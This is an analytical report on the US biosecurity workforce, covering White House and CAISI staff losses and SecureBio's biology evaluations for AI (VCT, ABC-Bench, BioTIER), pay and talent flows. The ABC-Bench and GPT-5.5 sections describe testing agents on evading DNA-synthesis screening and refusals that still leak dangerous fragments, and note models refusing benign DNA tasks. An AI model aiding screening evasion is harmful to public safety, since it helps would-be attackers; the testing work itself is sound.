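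Frequent changes of leadership can't help. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In October CNA carried a report that three senior officials would move from the institute to the White House. Their names and specialities are not public, so it is unclear whether the chemical and biological team lost anyone. The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had seen departures and had no permanent head. Citing two unnamed former officials, it also reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope that being closer to the president will bring the institute more money, while others fear that the White House will soften its findings.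 A scientist who left a university or a company to do independent testing might well see that risk of interference as a reason to leave.

### How the White House team shrank

The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that the White House biosecurity staff shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the end of the Biden administration, the team had as many as 30 people, who coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on science. Most of the details come from former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation.

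| What the Post reported | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| As many as 30 people at the end of the Biden term | Three unnamed former officials |
| A rapid decline after Trump's return | The same three and a fourth |
| At times, nobody dedicated solely to biosecurity | Three of the former officials |
| Closure of a National Security Council unit for health security | Two of the former officials |
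| Removal of all staff from the pandemic office, and its revival in spring 2026 | The Post's own account, with no source given |

Several people with direct knowledge gave similar accounts, so the general picture is fairly credible, though they may have been inclined to think well of their former team. The two headline numbers measure slightly different things. "As many as" 30 is a peak and counts everyone focused on biological security, while the later zero excludes anyone who also had other duties. The former officials said a changing group of stand-ins still gave biological threats some attention: a junior fellow without a clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force physician who had previously advised the White House's medical staff.

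Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared. In 2025, CSIS separately described the office as leaderless after a top official, Gerald Parker, resigned.

The White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing, but an official called the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks "clear and ongoing" and said it had been developing policy for over a year. The dispute was partly about the rules for screening DNA orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the Biden-era policy within 90 days, but it was more than a year overdue when the Post published its report. The official said the existing policy was inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it, and that the administration was strengthening it.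 A lack of experts may have caused the delay, but so might disagreement about what the policy should require.

In a reply to the Post, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* warned against treating every reorganisation as a decline. The administration had moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefence work that the separate pandemic office had kept apart from it. This point about structure is fair, and may explain how one office could close without the government dropping the subject. But the Atlantic Council also thought the White House now had too few people, and called for more biodefence staff on the National Security Council. It took its numbers from the Post, so it does not independently confirm them.

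The White House revived the pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. By August it was also reportedly launching an initiative on biological risk that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official, and OpenAI had recently briefed the White House on the subject. There is no public count of how many of the roughly 30 posts exist again or how many of the original staff hold them.

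### Who dismissed people, and who recruited them

The timing points to the administration as the main cause. AI developers began to need biosecurity specialists in 2023, but the White House team was still at or near full size more than a year later and started to shrink when the presidency changed hands. In April 2024, Trump had told Time magazine that he would probably disband the pandemic office, which Congress had mandated and which had opened the year before. Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024) notes that his first administration had closed the National Security Council's biodefence directorate. That happened before any AI developer had published a policy on biological risk, so the White House could lose its specialists without competition from AI.

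Timing alone can't rule out recruitment as a second cause, because Anthropic was advertising for biologists by early 2025, as the White House team was shrinking. An adviser who read Trump's remarks in 2024 might have started looking for another job months before anyone told her to leave. She would then be recorded as having resigned for a better offer, even though she would have stayed if the office had looked secure.

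Whether or not she formally resigned, the known facts suggest that the White House probably wouldn't have kept her post. The administration was deliberately cutting the council's staff, and there is no sign that it advertised senior biosecurity posts and failed to fill them. The unqualified stand-ins might suggest a shortage of candidates, but they could equally reflect how little the White House was trying to hire. CAISI, by contrast, did advertise, and it used a hiring power meant for severe shortages.

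The government may have lost fewer than 30 experts when the team shrank from 30 people to almost none. White House offices often borrow staff from other agencies, and a biologist who went back to the health department would still be a federal employee. Some political appointees would have left with President Biden in any case. Working out the real loss would require a list of each team member's home agency and next employer, and no such list is public.

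The Post named nobody who had left the White House team for an AI job. Former White House staff whose later work is public have gone to several kinds of employer:

- Guerra went to RAND and CAISI, and is now at RAND again.
- Beth Cameron is at Brown University.
- David Relman, who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, is a professor of medicine at Stanford.
- Samantha Arnett, once on the National Security Council staff, is at OpenAI.

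Others still contribute through public argument. Raj Panjabi, once the top White House biosecurity official, has called for clear triggers for government action on AI and biology before a crisis, because he considers voluntary safeguards insufficient (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

Arnett is the only one of them known to work for an AI developer, but AI companies rarely name their biosecurity staff, so there may be more. Guerra left before the cuts, and others on the list may have too, so the list is a poor guide to what happened to the people who lost their posts in 2025.

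### Whether the government could get them back

Some former officials may have stayed in the field only because AI employers hired them when the government no longer wanted them. The administration had proposed large cuts at the main health agencies, including $3.6 billion at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CSIS reported that biosecurity staff were already dwindling across the government. A biodefence analyst who moved to pharmaceutical marketing in 2025 would probably know less about biological weapons by 2028, while one who spent those years investigating misuse at OpenAI would know more, at least about AI, and could brief her former colleagues.

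The public evidence suggests, though, that AI companies have played only a small part in preserving this expertise, and that universities and RAND have done more. Universities and RAND also let people publish, which makes their knowledge easier for a future administration to use.

The biodefence directorate shows how such a recovery can work. Trump's first administration closed it, and President Biden reinstated it. Cameron, who had helped to establish the original and knew how to run it, was willing to return and help rebuild it.

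A specialist at an AI developer might be harder to bring back to government. Based on advertised pay, she could lose more than $100,000 a year, and she might need a new clearance. If she owned shares in her former employer, she would have a conflict of interest in any decision that affected it. She would also face a political risk, since Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If someone can lose a government job within four days because of industry experience, a biologist at Anthropic has good reason to be cautious about applying for one.

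Both arguments can be right at different times. Someone who left for an AI job in 2025 probably did the White House little harm if the administration was abolishing their post. Once this White House or a later one tries to hire experienced people again, it will have to compete with such jobs. Losing staff to them would also do more damage at CAISI than at the White House, because CAISI still exists, has a growing list of tasks and needs the same mix of skills that AI developers want.

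Kratsios has suggested recruiting people for "tours of duty", short periods in government after which they return to industry. This could suit biologists who would accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. It would work best if AI developers agreed to hold the biologists' jobs open. If a biologist were on loan from OpenAI, CAISI would have to keep them away from tests of OpenAI's models, which would be awkward for a team of only a few people.

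## SecureBio and the organisations that write biological tests for AI

SecureBio is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent pandemics. It is a CAISI contractor, and Anthropic used its virology test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its staff publish far more about their careers and methods than AI developers do. It has both a disease-detection group and an AI group, so an outsider can compare how the two have grown.

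### How a pandemic-prevention nonprofit gained an AI group

The detection group, the older of the two, looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. It began in 2021 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an MIT project that later moved to SecureBio in stages, SecureBio said when it renamed the group in March 2026.

In a note that accompanies Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, calls the AI group a "bootstrapped initiative" that responded to AI developers' demand for ways to understand what their models could do in biology. This demand created jobs at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, rather than at the AI companies.

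Mueller met Seth Donoughe in February 2024 and recruited him to lead the group. Donoughe had a Harvard doctorate in organismic and evolutionary biology, according to MATS's *Seth Donoughe*, and was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago who built computational models of how cells signal and form tissues. By his own account, he spent 16 years as a research biologist. He moved from cell biology into biosecurity when SecureBio hired him.

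Jasper Götting joined that spring to help lead the group's first big project. According to his MATS profile, he earned a doctorate in virology from Hannover Medical School, then held a research fellowship at Convergent Research, where he worked on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that disinfects air. His move took a trained virologist away from work on cleaner air, which would slow a respiratory pandemic whether or not AI had anything to do with it. There is no public record of whether Convergent Research replaced him.

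In 2026 Donoughe left SecureBio for RAND, where he works on emergency readiness and on closer ties among the people who would have to respond. He wrote that SecureBio had neither the position nor the resources for that kind of coordination. He remains a senior adviser there.

For once, the public record also shows who filled the post. SecureBio promoted Götting to director, and three colleagues lead parts of the group under him:

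- Andrew Liu previously worked on tracing engineered DNA to its makers and on secure screening of DNA orders.
- Jon Sanders built equipment for sampling the deep ocean and studied the microbes that live in animals.
- Samira Nedungadi runs the engineering team.

Counting Donoughe, two of these five leaders came from biosecurity and two from other parts of biology, while Mueller's note does not describe Nedungadi's earlier career. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the AI group's leadership seems to include about as many newcomers to biosecurity as people who already worked in it. Mueller adds that the staff resisted the temptation to join a biotech or AI company "in pursuit of riches". He was writing a tribute, so some generosity is to be expected, but if he is right, SecureBio has kept a few people at a nonprofit who would otherwise have gone to an AI developer.

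### Whether the AI group crowded out disease detection

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI group tripled its headcount in 2025, but they don't give the number of staff.

The detection group also grew. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026) reports that the group hired five people for computational and laboratory roles and moved into 7,500 square feet of laboratory space that April. The group collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in one respiratory season. Its wastewater work had detected measles 21 times, and its fastest run from sample to result took seven days.

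The Nucleic Acid Observatory and the AI group could compete for staff or money. They need somewhat different staff, since a person who prepares sewage samples for sequencing is not an obvious choice to write virology questions, though computational biologists could work in either group. Competition for money is more plausible, because the Observatory named Open Philanthropy as its main funder and the AI group has a multi-year grant from it. Some of that grant might otherwise have paid for more wastewater sequencing. But the AI group also earns money from AI developers and governments that want models tested, and they would probably not have funded wastewater sequencing instead.

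There is no public evidence that SecureBio's AI group has crowded out its detection group, though nobody can check whether the detection group would have grown faster without it. In one clear case, the AI group's skills helped with disease surveillance without anyone having to change employers. The two groups built a tool that examines suspicious genetic sequences, adds context and passes the most worrying ones to a human expert. According to SecureBio, AI models had cut the detection group's human review work by about 80 per cent by June 2026.

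### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known product, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), turns biologists' knowledge of how experiments go wrong into a test that others can use. A typical question describes what a virologist did, often with a photograph of the result, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. People usually learn such things from colleagues in the laboratory rather than from textbooks.

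*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio wrote its virology test. The team recruited virologists by email and at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. Each needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Sixty-eight people contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of them with images. The team left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

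AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test's release, gives the number of virologists as 57. That may be the number whose questions passed the review, but neither account explains the difference.

To measure human performance, SecureBio gave virologists questions only from areas in which they claimed expertise, leaving out any they had written or reviewed. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1 per cent.

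| Who answered | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% (average) | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on SecureBio's test. Nobody noticed for about a year because SecureBio had not yet written the test when the model came out.

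The virologists' average of 22 per cent is low partly because the marking is strict. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option, so a virologist who picks two of the three correct options in a list of ten gets no marks. In the lab, she could try one remedy and, if it failed, ask a colleague. The score therefore doesn't mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five of their own problems.

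SecureBio's explanation for the gap is that each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. A single virologist often departs from that consensus, while a model trained on the writing of thousands is good at finding it. A later result fits this explanation. Richard Moulange, who manages policy on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that the best teams of experts reached about 40 per cent, close to o3's score. A model that performs like a small group of specialists is still a serious concern, because a would-be attacker is unlikely to have such a group to ask.

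The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for SecureBio's test through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The questions are not public, but company safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety can get them.

Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk policies, and that its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came up throughout a House committee hearing. Epoch AI counts the VCT among the three most common public biology tests in developers' evaluations. The test was still in use in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results for its text-only questions. That report puts the full test at 279 questions, fewer than SecureBio's 322, so different versions may be in circulation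 and their scores may not be strictly comparable.

Dozens of virologists contributed to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) without leaving their posts, and their work is reused each time the test is run on a new model. Of the ways AI developers can get biological expertise, this probably draws the fewest people away from the biosecurity field.

It's less clear how much the rest of biosecurity has gained. A DNA-synthesis firm can't use the VCT to screen orders. A health ministry could take into account in its planning that written advice on failed experiments is no longer scarce, but only if it hears about the result. Moulange says he often meets specialists in biosecurity or security studies who insist that models can't overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier and have never heard of the test. Even its contributors were slow to act on it. When SecureBio asked some of them whether a model as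 good as they were would help in the laboratory, almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using one.

### ABC-Bench and the tests that followed

Unlike the VCT, which measures advice, SecureBio's ABC-Bench measures whether an AI agent can do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, trying to get a sequence past the screening of DNA orders, and programming a liquid-handling laboratory robot.

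A computer marks the results, so a company can repeat the test on each new model without paying a biologist. To set the human baseline, SecureBio recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar experience who could program in Python, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. The biologists' average scores were 33, 22 and 20 per cent. All eight models beat the median expert on every task, though several refused the DNA tasks so often that their scores on them mean little.

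The experts spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, close to the five-hour limit for each, so they might have narrowed the gap with more time. Many also lost marks through programming errors, which a biologist working with a software engineer would have avoided. The robot task has stronger physical evidence, because in three separate laboratory runs, code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high led to correctly assembled DNA after a human assistant had passed error messages back to the model.

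On ABC-Bench, models did worst at evading DNA-synthesis screening, a task for which no published method exists. This is somewhat reassuring for DNA-synthesis firms, but firms that rely on screening will want to know when models get better at evading it. ABC-Bench can show this, at least to whoever runs the test.

SecureBio has also produced material that goes directly into safeguards, such as BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. SecureBio publishes its scores for models from nine companies on an open dashboard, so health agency staff can read them without special access.

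### Other employers between the two fields

SecureBio is one of several organisations that hire biologists to work on AI but do not develop it themselves. Some are commercial. Gryphon Scientific was a small biosecurity consultancy until the professional-services firm Deloitte took over its business in 2024. A list of moves by employer would wrongly show a Gryphon scientist who stayed on in the same job as having left biosecurity. Another contractor, Signature Science (2026), designs laboratory tests of whether AI helps people with biological and chemical work, and has an "AI Biosafety Lead", Danielle LeSassier.

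RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology is more like a research institute. Stephanie Guerra, who went there from CAISI, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that its biosecurity experts, biotechnologists, AI engineers and policy analysts all work in the same organisation. The centre's staff list includes a head of biorisk and resilience, Henry Willis, and a head of AI security. With Donoughe's arrival, RAND now has people from both a government AI institute and the main nonprofit that writes biological tests for AI.

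Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, hires people for laboratory work. It ran the eight-week novice trial that found no clear overall advantage from AI, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has published reflections by one of the researchers. According to Tessa and Anemone, Active Site has since moved into 15,000 square feet of laboratory and office space and taken on eight people, including two fellows and two interns. It was also running experiments to inform the rules on DNA synthesis. For a bench scientist who wants to work on AI risk and keep her practical skills, Active Site is a better fit than most jobs at an AI company.

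These employers share staff, authors and data. The ABC-Bench paper has an author who works at Active Site, and researchers from SecureBio and RAND jointly analysed the transcripts of Active Site's trial. This overlap helps knowledge spread, but it also means a fairly small circle of people produces and reviews much of the public evidence.

### Did the tests dwell too long on novices?

Moulange thinks the field's early work focused too much on novices. Around 2024, AI developers built their safety policies around whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. The usual argument was that novices had the most to gain. He suspects that convenience also played a part, because undergraduates are cheaper and easier to find than professors.

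He reasons that a novice may fail however good the advice is, and a state weapons programme can succeed without it. People in between, such as someone with a relevant doctorate or a moderately capable group, have the most to gain. He compares them to software engineers, who get more out of an AI coding tool than people who have never programmed. Moulange and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made this argument in 2024. He sees some confirmation in Anthropic's later trials, where participants with doctorates did much better with a model's help, though he admits the samples were small.

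The criticism applies better to company policies and human trials than to SecureBio's question sets. Moulange himself calls the VCT, which compares models with experts, one of the best tests in the field. World Class Biology, a newer SecureBio test with 96 questions, asks for knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts score below 15 per cent on it, while a version of GPT-5.5 scored 53 per cent. SecureBio assessed that model and concluded that its refusals probably limited the help a novice could get, but that the model might still help an experienced attacker plan.

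The one advantage of novice trials is their size. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, and even that was barely enough. Only about 6 per cent of participants, or four or five in each group, completed all three core tasks, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. A trial with 153 experienced virologists would be far more informative about the attackers Moulange worries about, but it would take eight weeks of work from people whom public-health laboratories need. Following his advice would probably improve the tests but put more strain on the biosecurity workforce.

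### Two ways of thinking about an attack

Some biosecurity practitioners think that the people testing AI have started with the wrong question. Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She found that AI researchers tend to ask how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whereas practitioners ask what has stopped people so far. Part of the practitioners' answer is that biological weapons are unattractive because an attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which weapon an attacker chooses.

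If Olvera is right, a high score on the VCT shows that one obstacle has shrunk, but the others remain. She also argues that the practitioners who best understand the risk seldom write about it in public, leaving that to advocacy and policy groups, which have an incentive to stress the worst cases. SecureBio has a similar incentive, since alarm about AI and biology increases demand for its tests.

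Practitioners also disagree with one another. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse a viral genome. For universities alone, Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people, and Michael Montague, who works at two other research organisations, estimated 40 to 70. Both are experienced biologists, so the roughly hundredfold gap can't be blamed on AI researchers misunderstanding biology. The two experts differed mainly over how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice long, unsupervised work at night.

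At a 2025 roundtable, more than 50 AI and biosecurity experts disagreed about how quickly AI would translate into real capability but broadly supported several layers of defence, including safeguards on models, DNA screening and outbreak preparedness. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some wanted more structured collaboration between AI developers and biosecurity experts, with a public channel for general findings and a protected one for sensitive details. One participant complained that the research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

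Test-writers have taken some of the practitioners' concerns into account. Liu and colleagues argue that tests should draw on past bioterrorist attempts and cover successive steps towards harm, though they acknowledge that their own three tasks leave out many steps. Active Site's trial tested the practitioners' main claim, that written knowledge is not enough in a laboratory, and the result mostly supported it.

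According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, SecureBio and RAND researchers later analysed the transcripts and found that the models had frequently given novices incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A better model might not make these mistakes, so the mid-2025 trial may be a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models. However, none of these tests measures how many people want to carry out a biological attack, which practitioners rightly say matters at least as much.

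### When experts can no longer write the answer key

As he left, Donoughe raised a problem with biology tests for AI. The tests depend on experts to write the questions and other experts to check the answers. Once a model outperforms the most capable scientists, those experts can no longer say with confidence which answer is right.

There were early signs of this in the VCT, where SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers in a few cases. By April 2026 the GPT-5.5 version had outscored every virologist who had taken the test, yet it was still marked wrong on nearly half the questions. Some of those answers are surely mistakes, but others may be correct and the answer key wrong, and it would take a very good virologist to tell which.

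Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about newer models, but that a harder set still distinguishes between them. That gives test-writers some time, though perhaps not much at the current pace.

Donoughe's proposed solution is to ask models questions that no human can answer yet but that an experiment can settle. For example, a model might predict the result of a new laboratory study, and researchers would then run the study to check the prediction. SecureBio has built a test like this for CAISI, called Predictive Bio-Bench, from unpublished biological data. Donoughe concedes that this approach won't work for new ideas, theories or judgements about what to research, because their value may take years to emerge. He thinks these are the most consequential parts of science.

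If the field goes this way, it will need new experimental data from biologists. A virologist could write VCT questions from memory in the evening, but an experiment that produces a new and reliable answer needs a laboratory, materials and perhaps months of work. SecureBio was already asking laboratories in June to contribute unpublished data. Biologists who kept working in laboratories may be more useful for testing AI than those who left to become full-time evaluators.

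### Who pays and who grants access

SecureBio's AI group depends on AI developers in several ways. Their industry body helped pay for the VCT and has since given grants for research on AI agents and on operational security. Several developers license its tests. SecureBio has also supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics that companies used to decide what to leave out of a model's training.

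SecureBio also depends on AI companies for access to their models. OpenAI let it use the pre-release GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the usual biological content filter off. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, and the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that the team could draw few conclusions from them. Longer access, or a version trained to refuse less, might have let the team learn more, but OpenAI decides whether to offer either.

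This doesn't seem to have silenced SecureBio, which published its assessment, including the finding that the model's refusals sometimes still contained useful parts of a dangerous answer. A milder conflict of interest may be harder to avoid. SecureBio advises companies on what their models should refuse, then uses BioTIER to measure whether the models refuse it. A company that followed the advice would tend to score well even if the advice had missed something important. An independent test written by other biologists would address this, but it would require still more specialists.

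SecureBio's other sources of funding reduce this dependence. It has a philanthropic grant and works for CAISI, and in February 2026 it announced that the European Commission had chosen it to develop biological tests. It also has at least some bargaining power, because developers were expanding their biological testing in September, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and few organisations can supply what SecureBio does.

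SecureBio has used that position to reserve one test, ABLE, for independent assessments rather than offer developers an open licence. ABLE tests whether AI agents can use specialised biological models to redesign proteins. Restricting access makes it harder for a company to train a model on the tasks beforehand. But SecureBio also gives up licence fees, so a philanthropist or a government has to cover more of the cost of keeping the test up to date.

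## Whether biosecurity is short of people or short of jobs

When a biosecurity specialist leaves for an AI job, the loss to the field depends largely on how easily her employer can replace her. Some funders and organisers say there are too few people for the work, while some job-seekers say there are too few jobs.

### Why some funders think people are scarce

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argued that a number of people in AI safety and policy should probably switch to biosecurity. She meant generalists who are good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done. She still considered AI much more dangerous, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. But she thought biology was far more neglected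 and offered plenty of straightforward work, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving sterilisation. In AI, people outside technical research often found it hard to tell whether their work helped.

Cotra said that biology was "definitely not my lane" and that she had taken the risk estimates largely from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work. When a reader asked what the biological figure covered, she guessed that it included attacks and accidents in which people used AI, but not a hostile AI releasing a pathogen to seize power. Better defences would also help against such a release, so her comparison may slightly understate the case for biosecurity. Another reader doubted that biology could cause an existential catastrophe, and someone replied with the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images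 of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms.

Cotra was writing about moves from AI to biosecurity, and she had in mind different people from those AI developers recruit. She thought a biology background was less necessary than readers might assume, and was especially keen on mechanical engineers and materials scientists. If biosecurity is short of people who can run a stockpiling project, a virologist leaving for OpenAI hardly affects that shortage.

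Abbey, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, made a related argument in early 2026. She credited training programmes with much of the growth in AI safety and thought biosecurity was now probably neglected by comparison. She asked organisations to run talks, workshops and research mentoring on four defences that should work against almost any pathogen:

- personal protective equipment, such as masks and respirators
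- "biohardening", which means physical barriers and layers of sterilisation, including cleaner indoor air
- early-warning systems that don't need to know in advance which pathogen to look for
- medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, that scientists can develop quickly after an outbreak starts.

Both writers worked for a funder, which may affect what they notice. A grantmaker that has money for a project but nobody to run it sees a shortage of people. It is less likely to hear from qualified applicants its grantees rejected.

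### Why some job-seekers think jobs are scarce

The evidence for a shortage of jobs is anecdotal. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, an engineering undergraduate describes looking for technical work on disease sensors and airborne pathogen monitoring. Every biosecurity listing the student saw on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per position. Many of the jobs were senior, and most university openings seemed to be for graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, usually in molecular biology. The student guessed that each job had 50 or more qualified applicants.

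The figure of 50 is little more than an impression, because a student can't see the other applicants' CVs. The figure of 300 is an observation, but it could easily overstate the competition. If the same 300 people apply for the same 20 jobs, each listing shows 300 applicants, although there are only 15 people for every job. Some of the 300 may also know nothing about the work. The Johns Hopkins fellowship's ratio of about ten applicants per place is better documented, but those places are not jobs.

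The student's account is useful because it concerns pathogen detection, one of the four defences for which Coefficient Giving wants more people. Cotra specifically encouraged engineers, yet this student, an engineer, wanted to do the work and couldn't see a way in. One possible explanation is that funders want people who will start a project, or lead one with little supervision, whereas an undergraduate needs an employer who has already created a post.

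Such posts may become more common. In July 2026, GCBR Organization Updates listed openings at Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections, and at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit hiring for respiratory protection and for research on buildings. Coefficient Giving had also recommended a grant for a biosecurity accelerator, which could help new organisations start and then hire.

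### Many beginners and few experienced people

Biosecurity can be short of both people and jobs if it has many beginners but few experienced people. A nonprofit with eight staff may not be able to spare anyone to train a graduate for two years. It is usually quicker to hire someone who already knows how a ministry buys masks or how a sequencing laboratory works, so the nonprofit advertises a senior post and struggles to fill it, while several hundred graduates compete for the few junior openings.

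The July newsletter fits this picture. Eleven employers had openings, with titles including chief operating officer, senior programme officer, science lead and staff research scientist. None of the research posts had a title indicating that it was suitable for a beginner. At least four employers were hiring for AI-related work. However, the newsletter covers a small network and refers readers to a larger job board, so it is only weak evidence about the whole field.

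If this picture is right, employers may refill senior posts within months, but with beginners, so a count of vacancies would show no damage. The best check would be to ask employers how long their senior posts stay open and how many applicants they consider good enough to interview. Employers have this information, but nobody seems to have collected and published it for biosecurity.

### What the different employers pay

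Pay affects whether people stay or leave. It can also be a sign that people are scarce, because employers who can't fill a post often raise the salary.

The table's salaries for OpenAI's red-teaming specialist, Anthropic's 2025 scientist and the two government posts come from the employers' own listings. Two others come from Konrad and one from Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The rest come from job-board copies of Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Policy, Chemical & Biological Risk* and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Program Lead, AIxBio*, a nonprofit's advertisement for someone to run a new fellowship.

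| Employer and post | Advertised yearly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research lead on chemical and biological risk | $460,000 or more, plus equity | Press report, January 2026 |
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | $295,000–$445,000 | Press report, July 2026 |
| Anthropic, biological safety research scientist | $300,000–$405,000 | Job-board copy, July 2026 |
| Anthropic, research scientist or engineer, CBRN | $280,000–$340,000 | Employer's listing, 2025 |
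| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | Press report, January 2026 |
| OpenAI, model policy | $207,000–$295,000, plus equity | Job-board copy, undated |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000, plus equity | Employer's listing, undated |
| CAISI, lead biologist | $121,785–$197,200 | Employer's listing, May 2026 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, programme lead | $110,000–$130,000 | Job-board copy, undated |
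| UK AI Security Institute, workstream lead | £74,605–£125,000 | Employer's listing, undated |

In July, Anthropic's minimum pay offer for a biological safety scientist was well above CAISI's maximum and more than twice the top of the nonprofit's range. The nonprofit comparison is rough because it uses only one job, and that job, programme lead, mainly involves organising other people's research.

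Britain's AI Security Institute expects people from outside the civil service to start at the bottom of its pay range, £74,605, or about $99,000 at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. It also pays £21,613 a year towards a pension. Civil servants can join on loan if their home department agrees, on terms that include their grade when they return. For a government laboratory that can't match the institute's pay, lending a virologist is probably better than losing one permanently.

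OpenAI seems to pay most for skill in training models, rather than for biosecurity experience. Its red-teaming specialist needs at least eight years of technical CBRN work but has the lowest starting salary of any developer post in the table. That salary is within CAISI's range, although CAISI can't offer shares. The specialist can work remotely, which may explain some of the lower starting pay. The research lead, for whom biosecurity knowledge was optional, gets at least $460,000. A job-board copy of what looks like the researcher's post, which did not ask for a background in biology, lists up to $460,000 plus equity, according to OpenAI. The highest salaries may therefore not be open to a biodefence veteran who doesn't program.

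There is weak evidence that pay is rising. Anthropic advertised for a biological safety research scientist with maximum pay of $320,000 in April 2026 and $405,000 in July, with a minimum of $300,000 both times. Anthropic may have been struggling to find people, or it may have widened the range to include a more senior candidate. The two advertisements also list different locations. Pay did not rise steadily, since the April maximum was below the $340,000 that Anthropic had offered its CBRN scientist in 2025.

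None of this is much evidence about whether biosecurity staff are scarce outside AI. A university centre that can't afford to raise salaries will keep pay flat however badly it needs people, so evidence of a general shortage would have to come from unfilled posts at such centres.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula shows how the different claims fit together:

Net loss = N × [c × (1 − b × q) − s]

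The result is measured in units of one experienced person's full-time work. N is the number of people who move to AI jobs, and c is the share of them who would otherwise have stayed in biosecurity. b is the share of the posts they leave that their former employers refill, and q is the fraction of the departing specialist's work that a replacement does. s is the share of a mover's new work that still serves biosecurity.

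The brackets measure the loss against what would have happened without the AI jobs, so only the share c counts. That loss shrinks by b × q, the work the field gets back from replacements. The formula subtracts s for everyone who moves, including people who would have left anyway, because their new work may still be useful to biosecurity.

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Thirty movers would be a lot, because the British institute described its whole chemical and biological team, including engineers, as around 20 people when it advertised for the workstream lead.

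| Example | N | c | b | q | s | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most posts refilled, much of the new work useful | 30 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 |
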